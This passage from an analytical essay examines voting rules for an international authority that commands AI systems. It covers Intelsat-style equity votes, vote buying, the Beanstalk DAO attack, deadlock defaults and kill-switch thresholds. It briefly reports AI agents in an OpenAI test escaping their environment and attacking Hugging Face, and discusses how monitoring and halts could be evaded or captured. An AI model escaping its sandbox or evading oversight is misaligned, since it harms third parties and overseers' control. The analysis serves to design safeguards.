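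A treaty can reduce both problems. It could recalculate the weights every year from an average of the last three years, so that a sudden expansion counts only gradually, and cap each member's share below the level needed for a veto. New weights should take effect unless a large majority rejects them. If every change requires consent, as at the IMF, members whose shares are shrinking can block it.

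With weighted votes, the gate that checks the signatures would have to store each member's weight next to its key, and whoever can change those numbers can change who commands the systems. If the weights were based on the AI systems' own measurements of data centres, the systems would help decide how many votes each of their commanders has. Statisticians from the member states could use electricity bills and chip deliveries to compile their own figures, and the weights could stay unchanged until the two sets agreed.

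## Which coalitions could take control, and which could block?

Voting weights and thresholds together determine which groups of members can pass an order and which can block one. Any rule that makes it harder to form a group that can pass orders also makes it easier to form one that can block them.

Nine members can form 512 different groups, including the full membership and the empty group. A group can block an order exactly when the members outside it cannot pass one by themselves. If a treaty takes away a group's power to pass orders, the remaining members together gain the power to block. With equal votes and a threshold of five, 256 groups can pass an order and 256 can block one. With a threshold of six, the numbers are 130 and 382, and with seven they are 46 and 466. The two numbers always add up to 512, even with weighted votes or multiple chambers. Drafters can choose which groups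 can block, but they can't reduce the number that can pass orders without increasing the number that can block them.

### Who decides in "Intelsat for AGI"

Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI" is a good test case because it gives numbers for its nine founders. Members would stop training frontier models for AI research on their own, and one or more companies would build AGI for the project under contract. Votes follow equity, the shares that members receive for investing. The United States gets 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders get 15% between them. Another 10% goes to countries in good standing, which stay outside the project but agree not to train frontier models. Later buyers can purchase the remaining 23% in stages. Companies may buy equity but get no votes.

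Most decisions need only a simple majority, and no group without the United States can pass or block them, so the United States has all the power over these decisions by the Banzhaf index. Forethought intends this, and explains in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) that giving other countries meaningful influence over only a small number of decisions makes the plan more feasible and less likely to get stuck in bureaucracy.

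A lot therefore depends on which decisions count as major. The draft treaty's list includes the choice of company, limits on the document that governs the AI's behaviour, the deployment of a model, the release of its weights, the exclusion of would-be members, enforcement and amendments to the treaty. Enforcement would probably cover a halt like the one the nine-member authority had to consider that Saturday. But the list covers deploying a model and not instructing it afterwards. On a literal reading, the members would agree to switch a system on, and the United States could then tell it what to do, within the limits of the behaviour document. The list also omits the project's power to change the size of training run for which members need its permission. The list only gives what major decisions "include", so drafters could add both.

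Forethought gives two versions of the rule for major decisions. The summary requires two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders, while the draft treaty in the appendix requires only two thirds of the votes. The difference looks like an oversight in a note that Forethought describes as work in progress, but the choice of version determines whether the other eight founders have any real say.

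The figures below are calculated from the plan's numbers and do not come from Forethought. Under the founders' test, six of the nine founders must agree, so the United States needs five others. Any four founders can block, even if they own only a few points between them. The United States can also block alone, since it always has more than a third of the votes.

Without the founders' test, the result depends on how many votes exist. Suppose that unsold equity, companies' equity and the 10 points for countries in good standing carry no votes. (The plan doesn't settle whether those 10 points do, but these countries are not members.) The United States then has 52 of the 67 votes on the first day. It can pass every major decision alone until countries that join later have bought more than 11 points. If companies buy at least 12 of the 23 points on sale, those countries can't buy that many, and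 the United States keeps this power.

| Who votes besides the nine founders | Total votes | US share | Further votes the US needs for two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody yet | 67 | 78% | None |
| Countries in good standing, with 10 | 77 | 68% | None |
| Later members with 11, while companies hold 12 without votes | 78 | Exactly two thirds | None |
| Later members with all 23 | 90 | 58% | 8 |
| Later members with 23 and countries in good standing with 10 | 100 | 52% | About 14.7 |

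Counting the votes of countries in good standing does not change the starting position, as the second row shows. Even in the last row, the other eight founders cannot block a decision by refusing together, because the United States could get the 14.7 votes it needs from the remaining 33.

The draft treaty lists amendments as major decisions, so the United States could lawfully rewrite it alone on the first day, including the rule that the AI must not be loyal to any single country. The United States could also exclude countries whose purchases would take its share below two thirds and leave the equity to companies.

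The original Intelsat had a better rule. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States started with 60.1% of the votes and was guaranteed at least 50.5%. Important decisions also needed a fixed percentage from other members, so the United States could not make them without allies, however the vote total changed. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously. An AGI treaty could copy Intelsat's rule or restore the founders' test.

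The founders' test has its own weakness because the founders differ greatly in size. Only countries with more than 1% of the investment would sit on the project's board. If the eight smaller founders divided their 15 points according to the size of their economies, New Zealand would hold well under 1% and have no seat, yet its agreement could be the sixth one needed to pass the test.

The founders' test protects the others only if they can realistically refuse. Forethought lists threats they could make before the treaty exists, such as withholding the machines that make advanced chips. But several of these countries depend on American military protection, and the United States needs to persuade only five of the eight.

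### What a vote costs

The best evidence that governments pay for votes comes from the UN Security Council. Ten of its fifteen members serve two-year terms and cannot stand again immediately, so their votes are valuable only for a known period. *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006) uses this to compare the aid developing countries received during their terms with what they received in other years. Between 1946 and 2001, a seat raised a country's American aid by 59% on average.

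The increase in aid depended on how much the votes mattered. Kuziemko and Werker ranked years by the number of *New York Times* articles that mentioned the Council. Members received essentially no extra American aid in the quietest third of years and nearly 170% more in the busiest third. Aid rose in the year a country was elected to the Council and fell back soon after its term. The extra money would probably have lasted longer if the seat had simply drawn attention to the country's poverty. UN agencies also gave members about 53% more in important years, mostly, it seems, through UNICEF, the children's agency, over which the United States has long had great influence. The United States can also apply pressure by cutting aid, as it did to Yemen after Yemen refused to support the use of force against Iraq.

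Kuziemko and Werker did not look at how the members voted, but *Bilateral or Multilateral?* (Dreher, Lang and colleagues, 2021) examines votes on 2,530 proposed resolutions between 1946 and 2015. Only temporary members that voted with the United States received more money. Allies received it as direct American aid, while less friendly countries received it as loans from the IMF and the World Bank, where American voters were less likely to notice. *Dirty Work and the Domestic Politics of Aid* (Foncillas, Kersting and Kilby, 2026) finds that direct aid rewarded allies only when the same party controlled the presidency and Congress, and that World Bank loans rewarded other countries only when control was divided between parties.

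These studies suggest that votes in an international body have a price that rises with the stakes. They do not prove that money changed the outcome of any vote, since a government may collect a reward for voting as it would have voted anyway, and they cover only one buyer. Kuziemko and Werker cite an estimate that each elected member has less than 0.2% of the voting power in the Council. That ought to make its vote hardly worth buying, yet elected members still received money. A power index is therefore a poor guide to which members somebody will try to buy.

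In the nine-member authority, an order needs six votes, so a government must win over five others to pass one but only three to block one. Suppose a halt would cost the largest member's companies $10 million a day for 90 days, or $900 million. Promising three other governments $100 million each would cost a third as much, and the payments could look like ordinary development aid. If the authority later grew too large for every member to sit on its council, money might also influence who got a seat. *Foreign aid provision and election to the United Nations Security Council*, a 2025 study, found that states that give more aid are more likely to be elected to the Security Council.

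A vote buyer also needs to know that the seller voted as agreed, and a signed order proves who voted for it. *DAO Decentralization* (2023) presents a prototype program for buying votes in a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a group whose members vote with tradable tokens and whose programs carry out the result on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. The prototype pays members if and only if they vote as the buyer directs, and keeps their participation secret. The paper describes this as a realistic future threat, not a current one. Diplomats mostly vote in public, so a buyer can already check how they voted. A program like this would add secrecy and automatic payment, so the buyer and seller would not have to trust each other.

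The authority could hide who signed by using a signature scheme that produces one joint signature, which proves six members took part without revealing which six. But then a parliament could not check how its own delegate had voted, and nobody could identify a member that had signed two contradictory orders.

### Control through money and territory

A member can also influence the authority without buying votes, by paying for the work it wants done. Suppose mandatory contributions pay for enough computing for 40 inspections a month, and one rich member pays for another 60 on condition that they take place in countries it names. That member now chooses the location of 60% of the inspections, even though the council never voted to inspect its rivals more than its friends. Graham described the same thing happening at the UN.

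The simplest remedy is to accept only unconditional gifts. But the rich member might then give nothing, which would leave 40 inspections instead of 100. As a compromise, the treaty could require half of every gift to go into the common budget. In the example, the council would then allocate 70 inspections and the donor 30, if the donor still made the gift.

Hosting the computers gives a state more direct power. "Intelsat for AGI" would put half of the project's computing in the United States, partly to make the plan acceptable there and partly because American electricity is generally cheaper and its supply easier to expand. The host's police can enter the buildings, its courts can give orders to the staff, and its government can cut off the power, which would block every order that depends on those machines, whatever the treaty says about blocking coalitions. To give orders itself, the host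 would have to do more, such as seize the machines and replace the list of keys. Split model weights, sealed processors and the plan's kill switches make such a takeover harder, but they offer little protection against a power cut.

If the nine members hosted equal shares of the computing, no host could cut off more than a ninth of it. But the authority would have more sites to protect from thieves, and it would have to build some of them where electricity is expensive.

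A host can also exert control through the company that runs the systems. During Intelsat's first 15 years, its manager was COMSAT, a private American company that the US government had created by law. The president appointed three of COMSAT's 15 directors. Management began to pass to Intelsat itself under the permanent agreements of 1973, and the transition lasted until 1979. Forethought names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as possible contractors for an AGI project, and all three are American or have an American owner. The members would choose the contractor by a major decision, but they could not choose the law that applies to it. If an American court or agency gave the contractor a secret order, the engineers who maintain the systems might have to obey it.

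### A valid vote that emptied the treasury

In April 2022 a program belonging to Beanstalk carried out a captured vote, as its rules required. Beanstalk was a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) that issued a digital currency meant to keep a stable value. People who deposited certain assets received votes in proportion to their deposits. Under an emergency rule, two thirds of the votes could pass a proposal once it had been open for 24 hours, and the program would execute it immediately.

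The attacker first submitted a proposal to transfer Beanstalk's assets to an account they controlled. A day later, they took out a flash loan of about $1 billion. A flash loan needs no collateral because the blockchain cancels the whole transaction, including the loan, unless the borrower repays it within that transaction. According to CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit*, the attacker converted the borrowed money into assets that carried votes, deposited them, and voted for the proposal with more than 78% of the total. The program carried out the proposal, which emptied the reserves. The attacker then repaid the loan and kept about $76 million.

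The attacker used genuine votes, without forging anything or breaking into the program, so a gate that checked signatures would have let the order through. Veridise's *Flash loan governance vulnerability* describes the code as having done "precisely what its own logic called for".

Sigma Prime, a security firm, attributes the theft to the lack of a time delay in emergency votes. The 24-hour wait came before the vote, when the proposal had little support and few people had reason to worry about it, and the proposal could be executed as soon as it passed. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025) points to a different gap, that newly acquired assets carried votes immediately. Requiring members to hold assets for even one day before voting would have made a flash loan useless. A delay after the vote would have helped less, since it would only have given the other members time to react.

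Beanstalk's developers shut off voting and paused the program, according to Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022). As a human safeguard, Beanstalk later added a wallet that requires signatures from several people. This gave a few key-holders part of the control that the DAO had meant to give to all its members.

If votes depend on something that governments can buy, they can buy it just before an important decision. Under "Intelsat for AGI", a country could buy equity the week before a vote on deploying a model and sell it the week after. A rule that new equity carries no votes for its first year would prevent this. It would also discourage new members from joining and, under the draft treaty, extend the period in which the United States can pass major decisions alone.

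*SoK* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks on DAOs, covers 28 incidents, including Beanstalk. Most of the attacks exploited people and money, for example by buying up tokens, while professional audits concentrated on faults in the code. An authority could make the same mistake if it paid experts to test its gate but nobody to look for bribery. In the 26 DAOs whose weaknesses the survey measured, only about 5% of all tokens took part in an average vote, so an attacker could win with a small fraction of the tokens. The nine-member authority avoids this problem because its gate treats an absent member as a refusal. It would lose that protection if the treaty counted only the votes cast.

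### One member against 132

A single member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) can block appeals in trade disputes. The Appellate Body, which hears these appeals, needs at least three judges for a case. Members appoint the judges by consensus, so one objection can prevent an appointment. The United States has objected to all new appointments for years, and the body has heard no appeals since 2019. On 24 November 2026, Colombia proposed on behalf of 132 members to start filling the vacancies. It was the 102nd such attempt, and the United States again refused, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026).

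The WTO's Appellate Body has no judges because one member blocked new appointments as the judges' terms ran out. The members never voted to abolish it. A government that loses a case can now appeal to the empty body, and the ruling against it then has no effect. It "goes into the void", as the WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, put it in The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026). One member's refusal has therefore given every losing government a way to block its own case. She also said that the rest of the system still works, and members had brought 55 new cases by October.

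The United States says the Appellate Body created rights and obligations that members had never agreed to, and it has listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. Many members disagree. Under WTO rules, an appeal ruling stands unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it, so the United States could not overturn individual rulings it disliked. It believed it faced agency slack, and the strongest remedy available was to stop the Appellate Body from working. If an authority's members have no milder way to correct its AI systems, the authority should expect some members to stop those systems from working.

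Some WTO members have got round the block by agreeing to send appeals among themselves to arbitration, which two governments can arrange on their own. By March 2026, 61 members had joined this arrangement and it had settled two appeals, according to EIN Presswire's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*. Members of an AI authority could not easily do the same, because five governments cannot command systems that require six signatures.

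At the same WTO meeting in November 2026, the United States used a much weaker kind of block when it objected to Brazil's request for a panel to examine American tariffs. The objection only postponed the matter, because a second request succeeds unless all members oppose it. Intelsat's reduced requirement after 60 days worked similarly.

An AI authority would need many routine decisions to keep running, such as replacing expired keys, approving security updates, paying for electricity and appointing technicians. If each needs six votes, any four members can shut the authority down by refusing, without voting to close it. The treaty could instead let routine decisions take effect unless six members object. But the secretariat prepares these decisions, and it could then get many others past the members by calling them routine. A security update, for example, could change how the systems interpret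 orders.

### What the safeguards cost

The treaty could require more votes for irreversible orders. A mistaken halt costs money, but nobody can recall model weights once they are public. So the nine-member authority might require six votes for a temporary halt and eight for publishing weights or destroying a model. A government with one vote would then need seven others to pass an eight-vote order, but only one other to block it. That is acceptable when refusal is the safe choice, as with publishing weights, but it would also let two members prevent the destruction of a dangerous model. A high threshold therefore makes sense only for orders where wrongly refusing would do less harm than wrongly acting.

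Members could also avoid the higher threshold by repeating short halts. If six votes can halt a data centre for 30 days, the same six can renew the halt twelve times and close it for about a year. The gate could count the total days halted and require eight votes after the first 90. But then an operator that broke the rules would only have to wait out the 90 days and find two governments willing to refuse an extension.

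Another safeguard is a delay between the vote and its execution. If the gate held an order for 48 hours and sent the text to all nine capitals, a government would notice a signature made with its stolen key, and one that had misunderstood the text could say so. But a delay helps only if somebody can still stop the order. In November 2023 an attacker bought up tokens in Indexed Finance, a DAO that managed investment portfolios, and proposed to take control of its remaining funds. As Feichtinger and colleagues describe it, the other members narrowly voted this down. Six days later a second attacker came with more tokens, and the members did not have enough votes to defeat the proposal. Their only leverage was a proposal of their own, already under way, that would have permanently locked everyone out of the funds, and the attacker settled for about $10,000.

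The authority could let members withdraw their signatures during the 48 hours. Lido, another DAO, similarly holds a second round in which voters may only vote against a proposal or switch from yes to no. But an order with exactly six signatures would fail as soon as one signer withdrew. A government that wanted to stop it would know which six members had signed, and would have two days to find the one most open to pressure or payment. The treaty could instead give a small group the power to cancel orders. Some DAOs have guardians with this power, and Feichtinger and colleagues warn that a guardian can end up allowing only the decisions it likes.

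A delay also warns the operator. If an undeclared training run will finish in three days, a 48-hour delay uses up most of the time left, and the operator can copy the unfinished model to another site during it. It seems best to carry out short halts at once and delay only irreversible orders, where an error does the most harm.

A third safeguard is to put some matters beyond any vote. A treaty could forbid the systems to act outside data centres that members have declared. This would protect governments' own networks even from a majority of eight, but it would also have protected the operator of the undeclared run that Saturday. A limit on how much the systems can do is less rigid. Feichtinger and colleagues suggest capping what a DAO can spend on each proposal, and an authority could similarly limit its systems to halting five sites a week. A captured council would then need months to shut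 down a country's computing, which leaves time to resist. But if a dangerous model had spread to 50 data centres, the authority would need ten weeks to halt them all.

Somebody must also judge whether an order breaks a prohibition. If the AI systems judge this, they have a veto over the members. If a court does, the members have to appoint its judges, and they could leave the seats empty, as happened at the WTO. Builders can avoid the question for some acts by making the systems unable to carry them out, for example by not connecting them to any network outside the data centres. But the more capabilities the builders leave out, the less the systems can do in an unforeseen emergency.

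The members would also have to decide how to change a prohibition that turns out to be a mistake. If two thirds of the votes are enough, as in the draft treaty for "Intelsat for AGI", any coalition with that share could remove the prohibition. If every member must ratify the change, it may take even longer than the IMF's quota reform.

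## What happens when the members cannot agree in a crisis?

The treaty has to specify in advance what the AI systems will do while the members are arguing in a crisis, even if that is only to wait. At other times, a failed vote only delays the authority's work.

### How easily nine members can act

The sociologist James Coleman devised a measure of how easily a group can decide, in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (1968). His index is the share of all possible yes-no splits among the members in which the order passes. With nine equal members and a threshold of six votes, the order passes in 130 of the 512 possible splits, so the index is about 25%.

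Coleman also proposed two measures for individual members, which Leech thinks other scholars have neglected (*The Use of Coleman's Power Indices*, 2002). A member's power to prevent action is the share of winning vote splits that would fail if that member switched to no. Its power to initiate action is the share of losing vote splits that would pass if it switched to yes.

| Votes needed out of 9 | Coleman's index | One member's power to prevent action | One member's power to initiate action |
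|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 27% | 27% |
| 6 | 25% | 43% | 15% |
| 7 | 9% | 61% | 6% |
| 8 | 2% | 80% | 2% |
| 9 | 0.2% | 100% | 0.2% |

A member that insists on seven votes instead of six gains blocking power, but its chance of getting anything done falls by more than half. John Maynard Keynes raised this objection in 1943 while negotiating the design of the IMF for Britain. The Americans, with a third of the votes, wanted some major decisions to require four fifths of the votes. Keynes replied that the rule would limit their power to change things as much as it increased their power to stop changes. According to Leech, the Americans still wanted a veto because they did not trust the new institutions. Members of an AI authority would probably distrust it too.

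Coleman's index, like the Banzhaf index, treats every possible split of the votes as equally likely. Leech stresses that this describes what the rules allow, not how members behave. Coleman found that the UN Security Council's rules had nearly immobilised it from the beginning, and that enlarging it made this worse. If an abstention counts as a no, 2.8% of the possible splits could pass a resolution in the original Council of eleven, and 2.6% can in today's Council of fifteen. The figure for the Council of the European Union is 13.2%, according to *Voting power in the Council of the European Union* (2023), yet that body regularly passes laws.

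If each of the nine members instead has an 80% chance of supporting an order, independently of the rest, the order gets the six votes it needs 91% of the time. If the chance is 30%, it gets them less than 3% of the time. The rule can therefore work well when the danger is obvious to everyone and fail almost completely when it is not.

### How long a vote can take

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity problems escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives the date.

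| Date in July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 | The main part of the attack begins |
| 11–13 | The attack is at its height |
| 16 | Hugging Face makes the breach public |
| 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the breach affected its own data |
| 19 | An internal monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert |
| 20 | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
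| 21 | OpenAI accepts responsibility in public |

If the nine-member authority had overseen OpenAI, a council that could vote within a day would have needed evidence by 10 July to act before the worst of the attack. By 16 July a vote would have been too late, and the members would not have known whose agents to halt until 20 July. No voting rule could have made up for the missing alert. OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

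Even with perfect monitoring, a day might be too long. METR and Redwood Research, which studied the agents' transcripts for OpenAI, found that one agent worked out how to make Hugging Face's server return unrelated files. Within hours, hundreds of other agents were using the method. These were a company's agents in a test with weaker safeguards than its public products have, so the case is better evidence of how fast such an attack can spread than of how likely an authority's own systems would be to start one.

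Members also have to be awake and reachable. If each of nine members has an 80% chance of supporting an order and, independently, an 80% chance of being able to sign before the deadline, the chance of getting six signatures in time is 58%. It would be 91% if every supporter could sign in time. A duty officer with a signing device in every capital would raise the chance, provided that governments let the officer decide.

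### Four default rules

On Monday morning the authority's systems are monitoring 60 data centres and have paused one suspicious training run under an order that lapses at noon. Technicians find signs that an intruder has tampered with the systems' software. Five members, one short of the six votes needed, want to switch the systems off until somebody has checked them. Four want to keep them running, because the suspicious run would otherwise restart with nobody watching.

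The treaty could require the systems to keep following the last order. This is predictable and gives no official any new power. But the hold then continues past the date the members agreed on, and a system that may be under an intruder's control keeps its access to 60 data centres.

The systems could be set to stop if the members deadlock, which is the right result if the suspected intruder is real. Drafters also have to decide what happens to the equipment the systems control when they stop. In a power cut, a fire door should unlock so that people can get out, while a bank vault should stay locked. If the switch that holds back a training run releases it when the systems stop, anyone who can cause a deadlock can let the run continue.

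A minimal mode lies between the two. The systems might keep recording, keep existing holds in place for another week, and start nothing new. The members would have to list the permitted activities beforehand, and the list would rarely fit the emergency exactly. In this case, a system that an intruder controls would still be reading the records of 60 sites.

A named officer, probably the director, could decide instead. This is the only default that can respond to facts nobody foresaw, and it can work within minutes. But it defeats much of the purpose of command by vote, since the gate must accept the officer's key whenever the council fails to act.

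| Default | What happens on Monday | Which members gain by refusing to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | The hold continues and the systems keep working | Those who like the order in force |
| Stop | Monitoring ends at all 60 sites | Those with something to hide |
| Minimal mode | Recording and the hold continue, and nothing new starts | Those who want no new inspections |
| Named officer | The director decides | The director's allies |

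Under a six-vote rule, any four members can trigger the default by withholding their signatures. If the officer decides after a deadlock, four governments close to the director can put the director in command at any time. Drafters should therefore ask how much damage a default would do if four members caused it on purpose. By that test, a minimal mode looks best for most situations, with the officer allowed only to switch the systems into it. A government that wanted the authority paralysed would still have a reason to trigger this default.

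### Chip rules that expire

Aarne and Petrie worked through the same problem for AI chips that accept only signed rules. In their basic design, all the signatories must approve new rules, but a majority can extend the current rules, which might otherwise expire after three months. If nobody replaces or extends them in time, the chips lock down.

Two kinds of ransom are possible. A group can threaten to let the rules lapse and the chips lock, or it can keep the old rules going and demand a price for agreeing to new ones. The number of signatures needed for an extension decides who can do which. With nine signatories, it works like this:

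| Signatures needed to extend the rules | Fewest members who can lock the chips by refusing | Fewest members who can keep the old rules going |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 7 | 3 | 7 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 |

If all nine members must sign an extension, a member without any data centres could threaten to shut down the computing of the other eight at almost no loss to itself. Aarne and Petrie worry more about a state that has found a way round the controls on its own chips. It could refuse to sign, so that everyone else's chips stop while its own keep running.

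If one member's signature is enough to extend the current rules, nobody can threaten a lockdown. But a member that profits from those rules can veto every new set and extend the old ones every three months. In a crisis, that member could keep a newly discovered gap in the rules open for as long as it wanted.

With nine signatories, requiring five votes avoids the worst of both problems, but a majority requirement protects less when there are few signatories. With three blocs, a majority is two, so two of them can refuse an extension and make demands of the third, though this would lock their own chips too. Aarne and Petrie note that some people might welcome this pressure, because states could use it to win a fairer share of the benefits or stricter safety rules.

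Aarne and Petrie also consider accepting the veto, so that AI development continues only while every major party consents. They think this would be more feasible if it covered only the chips used for research and development. Chips that run finished systems would fall back on a "baseline ruleset", stricter rules that still allow small computations. With this fallback, a lapse would do much less harm, and the treaty might not need extensions at all. They expect the baseline to be very hard to build in early versions, and they doubt that major states would accept a long ban on frontier research.

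The length of the period creates a separate difficulty. A chip can keep running under the old rules until they lapse, so if members sign stricter rules the day after a three-month set begins, the slowest owners can ignore them for nearly three months. Shorter periods reduce this delay, and Aarne and Petrie suggest perhaps one month at first so that the designers can repair early faults quickly. But monthly expiry gives anyone who wants to extract concessions twelve deadlines a year instead of four, and an AI authority whose orders lapsed after three days would face more than a hundred.

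### Emergency rules that others have written

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty with emergency rules for AI in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers think that AI far more capable than people would probably cause human extinction. The treaty would ban the largest training runs. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would set policy by consensus, and existing policy would stay in place if members disagreed. A technical body under the Council would do the daily work, and any Council member could veto its decisions.

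If inaction poses a security risk, the technical body's Director-General can change certain limits, including how much computation a training run may use, without waiting for a vote. The change lasts thirty days and then needs the Council's approval. Scher and colleagues keep the Council small so that the agreement can adapt quickly, and Coleman's index supports this choice. The index is the share of possible vote combinations that would pass a proposal, which is 25% when two members must both agree and 3% when five must all agree.

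The veto is most dangerous in the situations where the treaty is most needed. If the technical body pauses an American training run because the model shows worrying abilities, the United States can veto the pause on its own. The draft also leaves unclear whether a Council member can strike down an urgent change before the thirty days are over, and it does not stop the Director-General from making a similar change on day 31. The Council can recall the Director-General, but if that takes consensus, as other active decisions do, one member can block the removal of a Director-General who is friendly to it.

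Oil-importing countries founded the International Energy Agency (IEA) in 1974 after the first oil crisis. Its emergency measures can start without a vote. If the group's oil supplies fall by 7% or more, the secretariat reports the shortfall, and the members must cut consumption and share oil unless the governing board votes otherwise by a special majority. So if the members cannot agree, the measures go ahead. A government that wants to stop them has to find allies quickly, whereas under an ordinary vote it could simply refuse.

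IEA members, however, usually release oil from their reserves by agreement. War broke out in the Middle East on 28 February 2026 and nearly closed the Strait of Hormuz to tankers. Eleven days later the IEA's 32 members agreed unanimously to release 400 million barrels, its largest release ever, as AzerNEWS's *IEA nations agree to release 400 million barrels of oil* and KIOS's *Countries agree to a historic release of stockpiled oil* (2026) reported. Unanimous support is only one of the 4.3 billion ways 32 members can vote, so by Coleman's index the decision had practically no chance. But the members all needed oil, and shared need is not a factor in the index.

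Carrying out the decision took much longer. On 7 October, about 100 million of the promised barrels had still not reached the market, according to Geo News' *IEA to accelerate oil reserve release, says 100m barrels still to come* (2026). An AI authority would avoid this delay for orders that its own systems can carry out, such as closing a switch. It would still face the delay when an order depended on governments, for instance to send police to a data centre that had cut its connection.

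Intelsat limited how long members could block some important decisions. After 60 days, the support that the United States needed from other members fell from 12.5% to 8.5%. According to Forethought, Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so with their support the United States no longer needed any European votes.

An AI authority could lower its voting threshold in the same way, but over hours. A halt might need seven votes for the first twelve hours, six for the next twelve and five after that, which would raise Coleman's index from 9% to 25% and then to 50%. But five members who already agreed would have little reason to compromise, since they could wait a day and win. The delay would also help the operator of a run that was nearly finished. A rising threshold would suit an emergency better, with five votes needed for a three-day hold, six to extend it to two weeks, and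 seven for anything longer.

The European Stability Mechanism, which lends to euro-area governments in financial trouble, normally needs the agreement of all members for important decisions. If the European Commission and the European Central Bank both conclude that the euro area's stability depends on a quick decision, 85% of the votes cast are enough. Votes follow the capital that each country has subscribed, so in an emergency only Germany, France and Italy, which each hold more than 15%, can block a decision alone. If an AI authority copied this rule and weighted votes by computing power, a small member could no longer block a halt by itself, but a large one still could.

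UN sanctions on Iran returned in 2025 because the Security Council could not agree to keep them lifted. The Council had lifted most of its sanctions under the 2015 nuclear deal. If a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, the sanctions would return unless the Council adopted a resolution within thirty days to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany complained on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, a resolution to continue the relief received four of the fifteen votes. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal to allow six more months also received four, and the sanctions came back at the end of the month. A British or French veto would have brought them back even if the other fourteen members had voted to continue the relief.

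Russia and China refuse to accept that the sanctions are in force again, and UN sanctions depend on governments to apply them. AI systems instructed to follow the same default would apply it at the deadline, even if the losing side considered it illegal. This would make the default more reliable, but governments could no longer leave a bad result unenforced while they negotiate.

### Who would have fired NATO's shared missiles

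In the early 1960s the United States proposed that NATO allies jointly own a fleet of 25 surface ships carrying 200 nuclear missiles, with crews from several countries. The Multilateral Force was meant to give West Germany and others a part in nuclear defence without nuclear weapons of their own. An American destroyer sailed with a mixed crew as a trial, and the sailors managed well enough, but the allies never settled who would have a vote on firing the missiles.

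The United States insisted on a veto. If the other owners had vetoes too, the Soviet Union might have doubted that they would ever fire the missiles. With five owners who must all agree, Coleman's index is 3%. If a majority could fire, the United States might have found itself in a nuclear war it had voted against. Some West German politicians hoped that majority voting would eventually replace the American veto, which alarmed others inside and outside the alliance. President Johnson stopped pressing for the plan at the end of 1964, and it lapsed.

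An AI authority's threat to halt a banned training run would deter operators less if it depended on a vote that might fail. Take an operator who would gain $300 million from a banned run and lose $500 million if the council halted it. If the operator puts the chance of a halt at 25%, the run is worth an average of $100 million. At 50%, it loses an average of $100 million. The operator will go ahead whenever the chance is below 37.5%. A council that often deadlocks would therefore face more banned runs, each requiring another vote.

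A mistaken halt does less harm than a mistaken missile launch. Nobody can undo a nuclear strike, so an alliance may reasonably prefer a rule under which it would almost never launch its missiles. A temporary halt of a training run costs money, but members can lift it within days. The council can therefore set a lower voting threshold for halts than an alliance could reasonably accept for launches.

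### Few to stop, many to start

NATO's plan would have let one government stop a launch but required several to begin one. People often suggest the same asymmetry for AI. Coleman gives the extreme case of a fire alarm, which any one person in a building can set off. If any one of nine members can raise the alarm, 511 of the 512 possible splits do so, an index of 99.8%. Forethought would give each founder of its project a kill switch that works the same way.

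The case for this asymmetry depends on how the harm of leaving dangerous systems on compares with the harm of stopping safe ones. If these harms are M and S, and p is the chance that the systems are dangerous when somebody wants to stop them, stopping is better on average when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × S. If M is twenty times S, members should stop the systems whenever p is above about 5%, so it makes sense to let a small group do it. If M equals S, they should stop the systems only when danger is more likely than not, and the asymmetry is no longer justified.

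Stopping the AI systems of an authority that inspects other people's computers can do great harm. The government hiding an undeclared training run has the strongest motive to stop the inspectors. If three members can stop the systems, that government needs only two allies, and a three-day stop is long enough for the run to finish. In an attack like the one on Hugging Face, the authority's systems might be all that is holding back several hundred hostile agents. If chips ran only while the systems kept renewing their permission, a stop by one member would shut down AI computing in nine countries.

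False alarms are also a problem. Coleman noted how hard they are to restrain when anyone can raise one. Suppose each of nine members has a 2% chance in any month of wanting to stop the systems for its own reasons, such as a quarrel over an inspection. If one member is enough to stop them, the probability of at least one stop in a year is 89%. If three must want it in the same month, the probability is under 1%, though it would be higher if some members were allies.

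As with changing and extending the chip rules, the thresholds for stopping and restarting the systems must add up to more than nine, or separate groups can give contradictory orders. Three to stop and seven to restart would satisfy this, but the three members who stopped the systems could then keep them off for good by refusing to sign a restart. The authority could prevent this by ending a stop after 48 hours unless six members confirm it, and by limiting how often each member may join one. The systems would then restart without a vote, which supporters of the asymmetry wanted to avoid, so a member that feared a serious fault would have two days to convince five others.

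A better arrangement would require more votes to end the systems' monitoring than to stop their other actions. Any three members might be able to stop the systems from closing sites or imposing holds, but six would have to agree to end monitoring. The Monday intruder may be interested only in the monitoring, so a simple recorder, separate from the AI systems and unable to act, should keep logging when everything else is off. The inspectors could then at least find out afterwards what had happened.

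### Invented emergencies

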